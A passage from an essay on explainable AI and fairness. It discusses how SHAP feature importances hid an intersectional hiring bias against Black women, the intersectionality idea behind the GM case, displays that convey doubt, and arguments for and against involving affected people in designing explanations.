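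They support this with a hiring model they built. It uses five facts about each applicant: teamwork, experience, willingness to work nights, gender and race. They trained it on invented data biased against Black women but not against Black men, white men or white women. They then gave it 120 applicants, with the same average qualifications in all four groups. The model rejected 72% of the applicants, including all ten Black women.

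SHAP gave race and gender low average importance. An expert would probably have dismissed these numbers as noise, since a model trained on unbiased data also gave both features a little importance. Huang and colleagues describe three ways in which the method hid the bias:

1. SHAP gives race and gender separate numbers, so it can't show that the model penalises only the combination.
2. It also tries out many changes that make no difference. If it changes a white man's race or his gender, but not both, the model treats him the same as before. These changes reduce the importance that SHAP gives to both features.
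3. Analysts usually average the numbers over all applicants. Suppose race has an importance of 0.30 for each of the ten Black women and 0.02 for each of the other 110 applicants. The overall average is (3 + 2.2)/120, or about 0.04.

When Huang and colleagues averaged the numbers for Black women alone, race and gender were much more important. An expert could have done this from the start, with the same software, if she had thought of it. (To confirm the bias, she would also have to change race and gender together and see whether the decisions changed.)

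The data were artificial, but people have missed the same thing in real life. In the 1970s, Black women who had lost their jobs at a General Motors plant in St. Louis sued the company for discrimination. The judge dismissed the claim because General Motors employed women, who were white, and Black people, who were men. He had the facts he needed but lacked the idea that a person's social identities can combine to produce disadvantages that none of them would produce alone. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw later used the case to develop that idea, known as intersectionality.

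Huang and colleagues argue that people outside a group often don't know about the biases it faces, and that recognising those biases in a model takes social knowledge. Even if experts checked every combination of features, somebody would still have to know which groups to look at first, because the checks would raise many false alarms. Huang and colleagues point out that real hiring systems may use about 100 features. If each were a yes-or-no fact, there would be 4,950 pairs of features and 19,800 groups defined by two facts. If a test had a 5% chance of a false alarm for each group, an expert would get about 990 false alarms.

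But the example doesn't show that affected people have to take part. In Huang and colleagues' solution, the experts learn about the history of intersectionality, which they could have done by reading, and then find the bias themselves. Huang and colleagues allow that people from outside a group can acquire the relevant knowledge, and that some experts belong to marginalised groups. Their claim is about what usually happens. It is most plausible for a bias that nobody has written about, because then only the people who experience it could tell the experts what to look for.

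### Displays that show doubt

Hancox-Li and Kumar also want marginalised people to take part in designing explanations, especially when a model allocates something they need, such as housing or healthcare. They would test methods on real problems with the people who will use them, instead of asking anonymous online workers to rate explanations without telling them what the explanations are for. They also suggest letting users help design the explanation method itself, not just click through its results.

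Hancox-Li and Kumar also propose changing how explanations look. A bar chart of feature importance makes each number seem exact and independent of the others. A designer could blur the bars for correlated features, or show several explanations side by side and help the user see how they differ. They also consider unfamiliar displays that force people to think, citing an artwork in which a plant's changing shape represented categories of email.

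Blurring suits some kinds of doubt better than others. In the earlier example, neighbourhood's importance was 0 under one version of SHAP and −4 under the other. A blurred bar from −4 to 0 would suggest that the true figure lay in between, but each number was an exact answer to a different question. Showing the two numbers side by side, each with the question it answers, would be much clearer.

Ambiguous displays are meant to make data scientists less complacent, and they might. Kaur and colleagues' results suggest that many data scientists would benefit from this. But such displays would be a bad way to tell someone why a lender refused her. A lender that wanted to avoid complaints might prefer to send her an ambiguous display, such as a picture of a plant. She needs a definite statement that could turn out to be false, so that she can hold the lender to account.

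### What participation has achieved

*The Right to AI* (2025) reviews nine projects in which people outside the technical team helped design AI systems. In one, patients, doctors and ethicists looked for biases in diagnostic tools, and the reported results included less diagnostic bias and more trust. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites studies in which involving front-line staff improved performance and revealed risks that developers might have missed.

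These results are encouraging, but they concern whole systems more than explanations, and a list of successful projects doesn't show that experts would have done worse alone. Researchers could test that by adapting Kaur and colleagues' experiment. They could plant several biases in a model, give it to teams of experts alone and to teams that included affected people, and count the biases and false alarms each team reported. This would also help answer critics who say that standpoint theorists lack evidence that their approach works better.

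### Objections to participation

Participation can be a formality. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) reports criticism of projects that hold a single workshop or focus group to get comments on something the designers have already made. For example, a lender could show its refusal letter to twenty customers, make only cosmetic changes, and claim it designed the letter with the community. *Co-Producing AI* finds that most participatory projects are still limited in scope, and *The Right to AI* says it is disputed whether they shift any power.

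The usual reply, that people should take part for longer and share in decisions, is sensible, but a lender might hold monthly meetings for years and ignore what participants say. It would help more if the lender had to say beforehand which choices were open, answer each proposal in writing, and let a regulator see the answers. Participants could then question the lender's reasons, and the regulator could act if those reasons were bad. Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude (2023), in *Towards Feminist Intersectional XAI*, want explanations to strengthen people's ability to respond to AI systems in this way, but they leave open whether for-profit companies would adopt their approach.

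Affected people also want different things. One refused applicant may want the quickest way to get a loan, another may want grounds for a complaint, and a third may want the lender to stop using her address. A small group of volunteers can't represent everyone a system affects, even when researchers take care to include a range of people. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) describes workshops about AI agents that had this limit, with 8, 6 and 43 participants, among them priests, journalists and retirees.

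Designers can sometimes settle disagreements by a vote. In WeBuildAI, one of the nine projects in *The Right to AI*, people involved in distributing donated food each helped to build a model of their own priorities, and the models then voted on where a donation should go. Each donation could go to only one place, so when people disagreed, the vote had to overrule some of them. Explanations don't always force that choice, because a lender can send one applicant a plan and another the evidence she needs for an appeal. The lender would still have to decide what to send people who didn't ask for anything in particular, and a vote might be a fair way to do that.

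A defender of separation can accept nearly all of this. If affected people help experts find biases they would have missed, that is an epistemic reason to include them, and it would persuade someone who cared only about understanding the model. Once somebody suggests looking at Black women separately, a person with no interest in justice can run the test. Huang and colleagues give this reply some support when they say that whether a perspective leads people towards the truth is an empirical question. They also quote Potochnik's point that accepting several models of the same thing doesn't mean accepting claims that contradict each other.

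Huang and colleagues could answer that the knowledge doesn't reach the experts by itself. If managers tend to disbelieve Black women who complain about hiring, the experts won't hear the complaint, however much they want to understand the model. The company would have to treat these women more fairly to learn what they know. This is a good reason to expect that the epistemic and social goals will often be hard to pursue separately.

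People may also have a claim to take part that doesn't depend on what they know. Tenants can reasonably expect a say in how a housing authority explains its decisions to them, even if a consultant could predict everything they would suggest. If experiments showed that experts found every planted bias without the tenants' help, the authority would lose its epistemic reason for inviting them, but they would still have a reason to object to being left out.
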